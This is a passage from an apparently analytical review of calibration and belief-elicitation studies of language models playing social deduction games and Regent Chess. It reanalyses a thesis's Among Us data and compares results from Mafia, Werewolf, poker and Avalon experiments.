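In Mirakhor's cross-play table, the base rate ranges from 0.022 to 0.062 depending on the model, but the rules imply at least 0.20. The base rates in the self-play charts, between 0.27 and 0.31, look much more plausible.

The cross-play table also contains too many verbalized answers for the number of games. It has 4,235,671 from 6,798 games, or about 623 per game, while the self-play charts have 109,066 from 1,920 games, or about 57 per game. In the largest set-up, a meeting with everyone alive produces 30 answers, because each of the five crewmates judges six players. Reaching 623 would take 21 such meetings. Mirakhor gives the limit on emergency meetings as two per game in one place and two per player in another. Even two per player would allow at most 17 meetings, 14 of them emergency meetings and three about dead bodies, and the smaller set-ups would produce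 fewer answers still.

Nearly all the extra answers in self-play are about crewmates. Multiplying each model's number of answers by its base rate gives about 15 answers about impostors per game in cross-play and 16 in self-play, while the number about crewmates rises from about 40 to about 608.

The Brier scores are inconsistent too. In the cross-play table they range from 0.012 to 0.033, averaging about 0.016 when weighted by each model's number of answers. In the text, however, Mirakhor gives the crewmates' cross-play Brier score as 0.190 against impostors from the same model family and 0.192 against those from other families. The charts support the higher figures. They show that each model's detection skill, which is 1 minus the Brier score, differs by no more than about 0.04 between self-play and cross-play. The self-play Brier score is near 0.18, so the cross-play score cannot be 0.016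 if both cover the same kind of answer.

Dilution by easy answers would account for most of this. Suppose the cross-play data include several hundred extra records per game in which the stated probability and the truth are both 0. A software error could create them, for instance by filling in zeros for questions that nobody asked. Three ratios calculated from the thesis's figures show how strong the dilution would have to be:

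- answers per game: 623 / 57 ≈ 11;
- base rate: 0.29 / 0.024 ≈ 12;
- Brier score: 0.19 / 0.016 ≈ 12.

For the open-weight models alone, which gave 93% of the cross-play answers, the ratio of base rates is about 13. Reversing a dilution of 11 to 13 times turns the pooled ECE of 0.009 into roughly

0.009 × 11 ≈ 0.10 to 0.009 × 13 ≈ 0.12.

The pooled ECE in self-play is 0.106.

Dividing the ECE by the base rate avoids having to estimate the dilution, because extra zeros reduce both in the same proportion. For verbalized answers, the ratio is 38% in cross-play and 37% in self-play, so by this measure the models were no better calibrated in cross-play.

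The token probabilities fit less well. Their ECE is about 53% of the base rate in cross-play and 93% in self-play, so either they really were better calibrated in cross-play or something besides added zeros affected them. All these calculations assume that the surplus answers are exact zeros, which only the raw data could confirm.

Mirakhor does not explain the low base rates or the two sets of Brier scores. The limitations section mentions that the models played only other models, the games used a single map and the speech filter is imperfect, but it raises no doubts about the calibration data. The university's record of Mirakhor's thesis shows no correction, and there appears to be no later paper or public dataset that would settle the matter.

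Until someone explains the discrepancy, the cross-play ECEs are not good evidence of calibration. Mirakhor also finds that calibration is equally good against impostors from the crewmates' own model family and from other families, with an ECE of 0.009 for each. Those ECEs come from the same 4.2 million answers, so they have the same problem.

### Calibration in self-play

The self-play data have plausible base rates and numbers of answers, though they may not be entirely clean. In games with four crewmates and one impostor, the open-weight models' base rate is 0.23, only slightly below the minimum of 0.25, so any dilution there must be small.

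The pooled ECE is 0.106 for verbalized probabilities and 0.273 for token probabilities. A player who answered 0% for every suspect would have an ECE of about 0.29, so the token probabilities are barely better calibrated. The table shows six of the 21 models, with Brier scores calculated from Mirakhor's reported detection skill.

| Model | Answers | Verbalized ECE | Token ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
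| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3,476 | 0.017 | – | 0.155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,768 | 0.053 | – | 0.143 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5,760 | 0.062 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,040 | 0.117 | 0.246 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10,648 | 0.164 | 0.262 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9,376 | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.214 |

Across all models, the verbalized ECE ranges from 0.017 to 0.182 and the token ECE from 0.204 to 0.421. Mirakhor's text gives a narrower range for the verbalized figures, 0.05 to 0.11, which leaves out the best model and several of the worst. It also places the pooled self-play results within 0.02 of perfect calibration in every bin. That cannot be right if the ECE is 0.106, because the ECE is the average of the bins' distances from perfect calibration.

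### Is the self-play error a sampling artifact?

Mirakhor calls the higher errors in self-play a "sample-size artifact". Each model gave at most about 10,000 answers in self-play, while some gave hundreds of thousands in cross-play. Small samples inflate the ECE, so the explanation is reasonable in principle, and we can estimate how much error they would cause.

For a perfectly calibrated player whose N independent answers are spread evenly over 15 bins, the approximation for sampling noise gives

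expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.39 × √15 / √N ≈ 1.2 / √N,

where 0.39 is the average of √(f(1 − f)) over the bins. With 109,066 independent answers, noise would produce an ECE of about 0.004. The answers within a game are not independent, however, and a very cautious allowance is to count each game as a single answer. With N = 1,920, the expected ECE is still only about 0.03, less than a third of the observed 0.106. For the token probabilities, which come from 1,320 games, it is also about 0.03, compared with an observed 0.273.

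The models evidently tend to err in the same direction, since pooling their answers barely lowers the calibration error. If their individual errors were mostly noise, some would be too high and others too low in the same bin, and pooling would partly cancel them. But the pooled verbalized ECE is 0.106, close to the individual models' average of 0.108, weighted by their numbers of answers. For token probabilities, both figures are about 0.27.

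Sample size does not explain the differences between models either. The three models that gave the most answers in self-play, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, have the three highest verbalized ECEs. GPT-5.4-Mini, which gave fewer than half as many answers as any of them, has the lowest.

The cross-play figures do not depend on huge samples either. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an ECE of 0.011 in cross-play, based on 14,976 answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave nearly as many answers in self-play and has an ECE of 0.164.

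For some closed models, though, noise could explain the whole error. If each player's role in each game counts as one independent observation, an average of six players per game gives 720 observations for each open-weight model and 360 for each closed one. Noise alone would then produce an expected ECE of about 0.045 for an open-weight model and 0.064 for a closed one. All 11 open-weight models have ECEs above that level, but five of the ten closed models do not: GPT-5.4-Mini, its reasoning version, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5.

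Those five models also have Brier scores between 0.143 and 0.176, while a player who knew only the base rate in each set-up would score about 0.20. Their stated beliefs may therefore be well calibrated and informative, so they support Mirakhor's conclusion better than the cross-play table does. The evidence is still limited, with only 60 games per model, and it does not extend to the other 16 models.

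### Do the answers improve on the base rate?

Combining the self-play results by set-up shows where the players' beliefs contain useful information.

| Set-up | Base rate | Verbalized ECE | Token ECE | Brier score of the base rate | Players' Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.23 | 0.094 | 0.217 | 0.177 | 0.129 | 0.27 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.27 |
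| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.37 | 0.174 | 0.329 | 0.233 | 0.251 | −0.08 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.32 | 0.145 | 0.294 | 0.218 | 0.224 | −0.03 |

With one impostor, the models' answers are clearly better than the base rate. With two, a player who ignored the game and stated the base rate would have done slightly better than the average model. This comparison is approximate because Mirakhor gives Brier scores for all 21 models but base rates and ECEs only for the open-weight ones. It is also unclear from the table of detection scores whether they come from before or after the discussion. Using the base rates at the start of each game gives nearly the same result, with skill scores of −0.05 and −0.01 for the two-impostor games.

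The answers in those games are not necessarily empty. The calibration term of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, or about 0.03 with four crewmates and two impostors. Given a Brier score of 0.251 and an uncertainty of 0.233, the resolution must be at least

0.233 + 0.030 − 0.251 = 0.012.

So the players seem to distinguish impostors from crewmates to some extent, but the errors in their stated probabilities cancel the benefit. Correcting the probabilities using earlier games might recover some of that benefit.

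Mirakhor attributes impostors' higher win rate in pairs mainly to their covering for each other, noting that detection skill falls "only modestly", from about 0.87 to 0.75. But detection skill is not comparable between set-ups with different base rates. Measured against the base rate, the crewmates' advantage disappears when impostors play in pairs, so poorer detection could explain much of the increase in impostor wins.

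### How well the two answer formats agree

Mirakhor argues that verbalized and token probabilities differ in distribution but not in accuracy. The verbalized answers cluster near 0 and 1, whereas more of the token probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The pooled ECEs support the claim about accuracy in cross-play, where they are close (0.009 and 0.012), but not in self-play, where they differ substantially (0.106 and 0.273).

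Individual answers in the two formats agree only weakly. Across 78,838 pairs from self-play, in which the same player judged the same suspect in both formats, the correlation is 0.34, so a straight-line prediction of one from the other would explain only about 11% of the variation. The verbalized probability is 0.084 higher on average. Mirakhor describes this as greater confidence, but a higher probability that someone is an impostor can be less certain, as when an answer moves from 10% to 40%.

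Mirakhor also states that the two formats agree on who is the most suspicious player, because most pairs fall on the same side of 50% in both formats. But most suspects are innocent, so two players with unrelated opinions would often both answer below 50%. Mirakhor does not report how often both formats give the same suspect the highest probability in a meeting, which would test the claim directly.

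Some of the disagreement may come from how the questions were asked. The token question is whether a player is "the Impostor", which implies that there is only one even when there are two. This cannot be the main cause of the poor token calibration, because the token ECE is also above 0.2 in one-impostor games. Mirakhor also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the belief probes for the two DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason before answering. This may partly explain why they have the highest token ECEs, 0.316 and 0.421.

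The choice of format matters less for comparisons between models. When Mirakhor used token probabilities to recalculate the correlations between the models' ratings and their belief-based scores, none changed by more than 0.04. Averages over thousands of answers can agree even when individual answers do not. But the format makes a large difference to individual answers, which a researcher needs in order to know what Blue believes about Red at a particular moment.

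### What the beliefs are used to show

Mirakhor uses the elicited beliefs to argue that win rates measure crewmates' detection but miss impostors' deception. In cross-play, a model's crewmate rating, calculated from its win rate, correlates at 0.81 with its detection skill. This result requires only that better models have lower Brier scores, not that they be well calibrated in absolute terms. It also holds, less strongly, within each of the four set-ups.

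Mirakhor also suggests that better detectors change their beliefs more decisively during discussion, but the thesis's own correlations are weak evidence of the opposite. In self-play, models that are better at detection tend to have more stable beliefs (a correlation of 0.35), and in cross-play, higher-rated crewmates change their beliefs slightly less.

The claim about deception rests on a measure called deceptive efficacy, the average drop in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting. Suppose that Blue, Green and Yellow put the probability that Red is an impostor at 30%, 40% and 20% before the discussion and 50%, 45% and 25% after it. Suspicion has risen by an average of 10 percentage points, so Red's deceptive efficacy is −0.10. In self-play, all 21 models have negative averages, from −0.167 to −0.005. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone.

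A negative average does not show that, because it is what one should expect from crewmates who reason well. Suppose Blue gives Red a one-third probability before a meeting. After the discussion, Blue's estimate will be either 50%, with probability 4/9, or 20%, with probability 5/9. These average to one-third, as they should for a coherent player. If Red really is the impostor, though, the 50% outcome is more likely, with probability

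(4/9 × 0.50) / (1/3) = 2/3.

Blue's average estimate in those cases is 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 20% = 40%. Red's deceptive efficacy is therefore about −0.07, even if Red's lies kept Blue from becoming much more suspicious. For any coherent listener, new evidence on average either raises the probability given to the truth or leaves it unchanged. The simulator's warnings about false alibis raise suspicion further.

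The measure also requires the beliefs stated before the discussion to be accurate, and the calibration test did not cover those. Mirakhor finds only a weak correlation, 0.22, between deceptive efficacy and impostors' ratings in cross-play, but the correlation between deceptive efficacy and win rates in self-play is 0.65. Mirakhor nevertheless describes the self-play relationship as "essentially flat" in the chart's caption. The self-play correlation may arise because weak models are bad at detecting impostors, so their own impostors draw less suspicion and win more often. To isolate the effect of an impostor's lies, a researcher could replay the same meeting with the impostor silent and compare the crewmates' suspicion in the two versions.

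## Measurements from Mafia, Werewolf, poker and chess

Researchers who measured stated beliefs in other games mostly found them less reliable than Mirakhor did in Among Us, especially when the players were confident. Their methods differed, though. Some compared beliefs with the recorded truth, some compared them with the correctly calculated answer, and others measured only how much beliefs changed after new evidence.

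### Confident judgments in Mafia

Karpov and colleagues asked players in seven-player Mafia games to name every other player's role and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They checked non-mafia players' answers against the engine's record, excluding answers of "Unknown". In all three batches of games, confident players were wrong far more often than their confidence implied.

| Batch | Games | Judgments with confidence 80–100 | Average confidence | Correct |
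|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in Russian | 30 | 722 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek, second batch | 10 | 743 | 85.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 8,714 | 86.5% | 49.0% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 722 judgments in the first batch come from only 22 games, but even if each game counted as a single observation, the standard error of the accuracy would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 22) ≈ 0.10,

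and the gap of 28 percentage points is nearly three times that.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the problem. Players had to name the exact role, so one who called the Doctor a Villager was marked wrong despite picking the right side. Some of the 279 errors in the first batch may be like this, and the players may have been better calibrated about who belonged to the mafia.

These results are also hard to compare with Mirakhor's because players could answer "Unknown." In the opening round of the first batch, they did so for 91.6% of their 2,526 answers and identified the mafia in only 13 of 842 chances. By the second round they identified 125 of 200, though those answers came from only 20 games. Mirakhor's players had to give a number, and a player without evidence could have stated the base rate, which is one in three in these Mafia games. If there were nine such answers for every confident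 judgment with a gap of 0.28, the calibration error would fall to 0.028, but the confident judgments would be just as misleading.

The players also misjudged one another's beliefs. In 5,301 comparisons, they predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, while the other player's own answer showed suspicion only 420 times. These comparisons are between two stated beliefs and do not involve the true roles.

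### A hidden royal piece in chess

The most extreme overconfidence appears in Regent Chess, a chess variant in which each side has one royal piece, the Regent, and capturing it wins the game. The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had language models play against a simple chess program with a fixed policy. On every turn, the model chose a move and named the squares it considered most likely to hold the opposing Regent, with a probability for each and a remainder for all the other pieces.

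Most of the games tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. In 80 games, it captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the Regent, and only one was.

These captures are not a fair sample of the model's beliefs. A player can capture only exposed pieces, which are less likely than others to be the Regent because the opposing program tends to put its Regent on a well-defended square that is not under attack. Suppose that, over many games, a player gives each of 100 pieces a 50% chance of being the Regent, and 50 of them are. These answers are perfectly calibrated. But if only 2 of the 50 Regents are exposed, compared with 25 of the 50 ordinary pieces, and the player captures every exposed piece, only 2 of its 27 captures, or 7%, will be Regents.

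The player could avoid this error by lowering its probabilities for the pieces it can see are exposed. Looking only at captures is therefore a kind of subgroup test. If a player fails it, the player's confidence will mislead anyone who relies on it at the moment of action. That moment matters for the systems Joshi is concerned about, which let a model act without human approval whenever it reports high confidence.

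Selection does not explain the whole failure, because the model also did worse than a uniform guess when Joshi scored every square it named on every turn after the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is the Regent. A uniform guess gives every surviving enemy piece the same probability. The model's Brier score was worse than this baseline's by 0.059 in one batch of games and 0.070 in the other.

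Joshi found that even a hand-built tracking program could hardly beat a uniform guess, because the opponent's policy makes the timing of transfers close to random. A sensible player would therefore have spread its probability over many pieces. The model was wrong to be confident when so little evidence was available.

This may be a general weakness of the model. Joshi notes that ConfidenceBench, a separate benchmark of stated confidence, ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models. Joshi argues against this explanation because about 99% of the excess Brier error at captures came from high-confidence captures, whereas a generally overconfident model should do badly everywhere. But any overconfident model would show this pattern, because the Brier score squares errors. A wrong answer of 80% adds 0.64 to the total, while a wrong answer of 10% adds only 0.01.

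Other models did better at captures, though the samples are very small. GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. When Joshi gave Gemini 3 Flash a larger output limit, it was right in 4 of 10. A model that is right half the time might be well calibrated if its stated probabilities were close to 50%.

### Newer models in the same chess game

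Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, later repeated the experiment with more games and newer models. Joshi first reran the original set-up with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and got much the same result, a Brier score 0.053 worse than the uniform guess. On the same day, the model scored only 0.010 worse in a rebuilt set-up, too little to distinguish from zero. The rebuilt set-up asked for the move and the belief in separate calls and let the model reason before answering, among other changes. Because Joshi made all the changes together, it is unclear which mattered.

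With the rebuilt set-up, newer models had better Brier scores than the uniform guess. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat it by 0.010 to 0.013, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.013 to 0.014 and GPT-5.6 by 0.007. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still worse than the uniform guess, by about 0.025 in 300 further games. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash was larger for captured pieces, where Flash-Lite's score was more than four times that of the uniform guess and 3.7 Flash's was about equal to it.

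The size of these differences depends partly on how many squares each model named. Gemini 3.7 Flash named more than eight per turn and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite between four and five. Extra squares with low probabilities are mostly easy answers, which lower the average error. Joshi therefore also scored the complete answers, including the remainder for unnamed pieces. Gemini 3.7 Flash still did better than the uniform guess in both sets of games. In one of them it scored 0.738 against 0.840, which gives a skill score of

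1 − 0.738/0.840 ≈ 0.12.

Its advantage shrank as games went on. One possible reason is that the king is a good guess early in the game, since the opponent usually makes its first transfer between its fourth and twelfth moves.

The newer models' answers therefore contain some information about where the Regent is, though these scores do not show whether they are calibrated.

### Suspicion of lies in Werewolf

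Two Werewolf studies report calibration results for suspicion, but they check it against what speakers admit to, not against roles. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had listeners rate each statement from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception). The speaker privately labeled the same statement as deceptive or honest, and this label served as the truth. Speakers labeled 69.4% of statements deceptive, so a listener who always answered 69.4% would have a Brier score of

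0.694 × 0.306 ≈ 0.21.

The actual listeners did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.29. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, they would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the players could identify werewolves. Villagers labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), and werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 (76%). Because the two rates are so close, a listener who knew every role could still have scored badly.

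*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins by getting voted out, to the same game. In these games the labels followed the roles much more closely. Werewolves and Jesters labeled nearly all their statements deceptive, and villagers labeled almost none. Listeners stated their confidence whenever they flagged a statement as deceptive, and the table shows how often the speaker's label agreed with the flag.

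| Stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 24% | 33% | 39% |
| 70–85% | 53% | 50% | 62% |
| 85–95% | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| 95–100% | 100% | 99% | no answers |

All six observed frequencies in the first two rows are below the confidence range the listeners stated, although Mittal describes the lower rows as close to perfect calibration. Each model's expected calibration error would be between 0.06 and 0.08 even if the average confidence in each row were as close to the observed frequency as the range allows.

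Above 85%, the listeners were nearly always right, unlike the confident players in Mafia. But the figures include werewolves, who have an unfair advantage because they know who their partner is and can be certain that the partner is lying.

### Poker beliefs and the calculated answer

If researchers can calculate the probability that the evidence supports, they can judge each answer separately. Poker allows this because the deck is known.

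In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hidden cards in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 answers with two calculated distributions. The card-only posterior counts the hands the opponent could hold, given the cards the model can see. The strategy-aware posterior also accounts for how the opponent has played.

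A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose that hands are either strong or weak, and that counting the unseen cards gives a 20% probability of a strong one. This is the card-only posterior. Then the opponent raises the bet. If it raises with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, the probability of a strong hand becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18/0.42 ≈ 43%.

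This is the strategy-aware posterior. A player who still said 20% would have ignored the raise.

Llama's answers were closer to the card-only posterior, which suggests that it made too little use of the opponent's play. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1, but too consistent to be chance.

The model also got the card odds wrong, giving "trash" hands, the weakest category, an average probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is before considering the specific evidence. Most possible poker hands are weak, so a player with no other information should expect a weak one.

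When the opponent acted, the model changed its beliefs, but the changes were almost unrelated to what the action implied. Their correlation with the correct changes was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", although the beliefs moved a good deal, and by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was weak or strong.

The strategy-aware posterior depends on assumptions about the opponent, unlike the card-only one, which follows from the deck alone. A model that expected a more reckless opponent could therefore reason correctly and still give a different answer. The figure for trash hands is the clearest evidence of error because no plausible style of play would make weak hands so rare on average.

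Some poker scores for beliefs do not measure calibration. *Poker Arena* (2026) bases 40% of its "prediction accuracy" score on errors in stated winning chances, 40% on whether the player names its own hand correctly, and 20% on the use of expert vocabulary such as "range" and "blocker". A player can therefore improve its score without improving its estimates.

### How accusations change beliefs

In Werewolf, most of the evidence is what players say about one another. Yang and colleagues studied how a single accusation changes a reader's ratings of the accuser and the accused on a scale from −3 (village) to +3 (wolf). They tested 29 models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each game had two wolves among seven players.

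Before reading the accusation, the models rated real wolves as more suspicious than villagers. The average difference was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion.

The accusations then changed the models' ratings of both players, but mostly of the accused. After a direct accusation by a villager, the models became 0.98 points more suspicious of the accused and 0.51 points less suspicious of the accuser. When the accuser was a wolf, the changes were 0.74 and 0.34. On average, the models treated an accusation as a sign that the accuser was innocent, even when the accuser was a wolf.

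When the models already trusted the accuser, they became about equally suspicious of the accused whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do not consider that a trusted accuser may be mistaken or lying. The comparison does not show this, because the models cannot see the accuser's role and should find two players equally persuasive if they seem equally trustworthy. The models may still have believed trusted players too readily, but testing that would require knowing how often such accusations were correct and what probability each rating stood for.

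The ratings are more informative when the models distrusted the accuser. Wolves know who the other wolves are and have good reason to accuse villagers, so an accusation from a likely wolf should count slightly in favor of the accused. The table shows how the ratings changed after an accusation from a wolf the models already distrusted.

| Models | Suspicion of the accused | Suspicion of the accuser |
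|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| 30 billion parameters or more | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Six commercial frontier models | −0.62 | +0.87 |

The smallest models moved in the wrong direction on both players, while the larger ones moved in the right one. The frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, were also the best at telling wolves from villagers beforehand, with a difference of 2.01 points. They still followed wolves they trusted, by 0.81 points. Yang and colleagues call the frontier results preliminary.

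The models saw their own earlier ratings when they stated the change, which may have anchored their answers and affected all these figures. Asking for a fresh rating would avoid this, but the model might then reconsider the whole game, and the change would no longer isolate the effect of the accusation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also had models judge Werewolf games that others had played. They tested whether a model's decisions were consistent with its probabilities, which is possible even if the probabilities are wrong.

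### A belief tracker outside the language model

In the board game Avalon, six players choose teams for a series of quests, and two of them are secretly evil and can sabotage any quest they join. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an agent built to play Avalon. GRAIL's beliefs become more accurate as a game goes on, but a program separate from the language model calculates them.

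The program is a factor graph, a network that uses rules and probabilities to link unknown quantities, in this case the other players' roles. One rule is that exactly two players are evil. Other links use a small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games, to estimate how likely a player is to be evil given the teams, votes and quest results so far. The program combines all this to find the most probable set of roles and gives each player a score.

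The language model reads the players' conversation and judges whether the current belief about each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns this answer into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, respectively. Rahimirad and colleagues choose β themselves, keeping it near zero in early rounds and raising it later. If β is 0.1, "higher" always means 60%, however strong the model considers the evidence.

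In games against other AI agents, GRAIL's beliefs clearly separated good players from evil ones and were mostly correct by the third round. Without the language model's replies, this took until the fourth or fifth round. GRAIL won 67% of 15 games against human opponents, compared with 27% for agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini.

This convergence is not evidence that a language model can report its own beliefs accurately, because the model never states a probability and the researchers decide how much its replies count. Some of the growth in confidence also comes from the program's design, which increases β as the game proceeds. Without the language model's replies, the program still won 75% of its games against AI opponents, even with a small model writing its messages. The results would not establish calibration even for the program, because they compare average beliefs about good and evil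 players.

Rahimirad and colleagues avoided asking for numbers because they expected language models to handle them badly. In their example, two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on one quest, Carol and Dave go on another, and both quests fail. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out. The sample answer in the paper gives all five players a 50% chance of being evil, which adds up to two and a half evil players rather than two.

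### Why the results differ

The table sets these studies beside Mirakhor's self-play results.

| Study and game | Models | Who answers | Answer format | Base rate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirakhor, Among Us | 21 models | Crewmates | Probability for each player | 20–40% impostors | ECE | 0.106 overall, 0.017–0.182 by model |
| Karpov and colleagues, Mafia | DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini | Players outside the mafia | Role and confidence, or "Unknown" | 33% mafia | Accuracy at confidence 80–100 | 49–61% correct |
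| Joshi, Regent Chess | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | The player | Probabilities for likely squares | One piece among up to 16 | Accuracy of captures at 50% or more | 1 of 62 correct |
| Joshi, Regent Chess, later study | Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 | The player | Probabilities for likely squares | One piece among up to 16 | Brier score against a uniform guess | Better by 0.007–0.014 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Werewolf | Language model agents | All listeners | Suspicion from 0 to 1 | 69% of statements | Brier score | 0.26–0.29, worse than the base rate |
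| Mittal, Werewolf with a Jester | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B | All listeners | Deception flag and confidence | 34–42% of statements | Accuracy by confidence | Overconfident below 85%, accurate above |
| Ilanyan and Jain, poker | Llama-3.1-70B | The player | Probabilities for types of hand | 66% trash hands | Distance from calculated answers | 17% for trash hands |
| Yang and colleagues, Werewolf | 40 configurations, six frontier models | A model reading the game | Rating from −3 to +3 | 33% wolves at the start | Change after an accusation | Mostly toward suspecting the accused |
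| Rahimirad and colleagues, Avalon | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 | A separate program | Calculated score | 40% evil at the start | Convergence on the true roles | Mostly correct by round three |

Some of the disagreement comes from which answers the researchers count. The same player could have an ECE of 0.106 over all its answers and a gap of 0.28 among its confident ones. Someone who wants to act on a model's confident accusations will learn more from the accuracy of those accusations than from an average over all answers.

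In Among Us, Mafia and Avalon, an ignorant player can give a calibrated answer by dividing the probability equally among the suspects. In poker, dividing it equally among the types of hand does not give a calibrated answer, because some types are much more common than others. Poker is therefore a harder test of whether a model knows the base rate.

The lie-checking in Mirakhor's simulator may also matter, because a confirmed lie justifies more confidence than the conversation alone would. The Mafia players had no similar help.

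Differences between the models are another likely cause. Newer or larger models did better in both the chess and the accusation studies, and recent commercial models had the lowest calibration errors in Among Us. Overconfidence by GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B is therefore weak evidence about current systems. But Joshi got clearly different results from the same model on the same day by changing the set-up, so a difference between two models in different studies may not be caused by the models at all.

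The answer format can determine which beliefs researchers are able to score. When Joshi asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a probability for every enemy piece, instead of only the likely ones, the share of valid answers in the first 25 turns fell from 90% to 25%. Most of the invalid answers left out a surviving piece or included one that was no longer there. Joshi excludes invalid answers from the scores, so with the longer format the scores would have covered only a quarter of the model's answers from those turns.

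A study could separate these causes most directly by giving the same models the same belief probe in several games, with and without the software's help, and reporting the accuracy of confident answers alongside the ECE and Brier score.

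## Whether the answer is stable, sincere and harmless to the game

Calibration scoring uses a player's answers as given. A player with a good score might still have answered differently if asked again a moment later, and being asked might have changed how it played. An impostor may not have been trying to answer truthfully.

### Asking the same question again

Karpov and colleagues tested repeatability by asking the same question five times at each of nine saved moments from five Mafia games. The five answers at each moment make ten pairs, or 90 in all. In 42 of these pairs (47%), the two answers named different top suspects.

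| Phase | Saved moments | Pairs with different top suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

With six other players to choose from, random picks would differ in five pairs out of six, or about 33 of 40, so the answers given during introductions were barely more consistent than chance. This is hardly a fault, because players have almost no evidence at that stage and there was no better suspect to name. The scoring may also have added disagreements. When several players tied for the highest score, Karpov and colleagues took the first one listed, so a model that gave every player the same score could appear to change its suspect just by listing the players in a different order.

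The voting result is more relevant to Mirakhor's calibration test, which uses answers given just before the vote. Those answers were perfectly consistent, but only three of the nine moments came from discussion or voting. If a third of such moments were unstable, all three would still be stable about 30% of the time. The consistency check also covers only the top suspect, so it could miss a fall in probability from 90% to 50% but register a shift of one percentage point that changes who ranks first.

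Studies outside games have measured how much a model's stated numbers vary when the same question is repeated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models five times for the probability that a patient had a given condition, and the standard deviation of the answers averaged about 0.10. The standard deviation was about 0.04 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which uses a longer procedure to build each forecast from separate factors. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that about 96% of the variance in a model's forecasts came from differences between cases and only 4% from repetition.

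A model that is well calibrated in one task can give inconsistent answers in another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest calibration error of all 21 models in Mirakhor's self-play games. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict survey respondents' answers ten times each. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats, GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 to 0.98.

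Researchers can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating questions even at temperature 0, because small numerical differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. It also warns that some services return a stored copy of an earlier reply, which makes the model's answers look more consistent than they are.

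### How unstable answers can be calibrated

Suppose Blue has four suspects, one of whom is the impostor, and no evidence about which. Each time a researcher asks, Blue picks a favorite at random and gives it 30%, gives another suspect 20% and gives the remaining two 25% each. Each suspect's true probability is 25%, so the expected calibration error is only 0.025. But if the researcher asks twice, Blue's two favorites will differ three times out of four.

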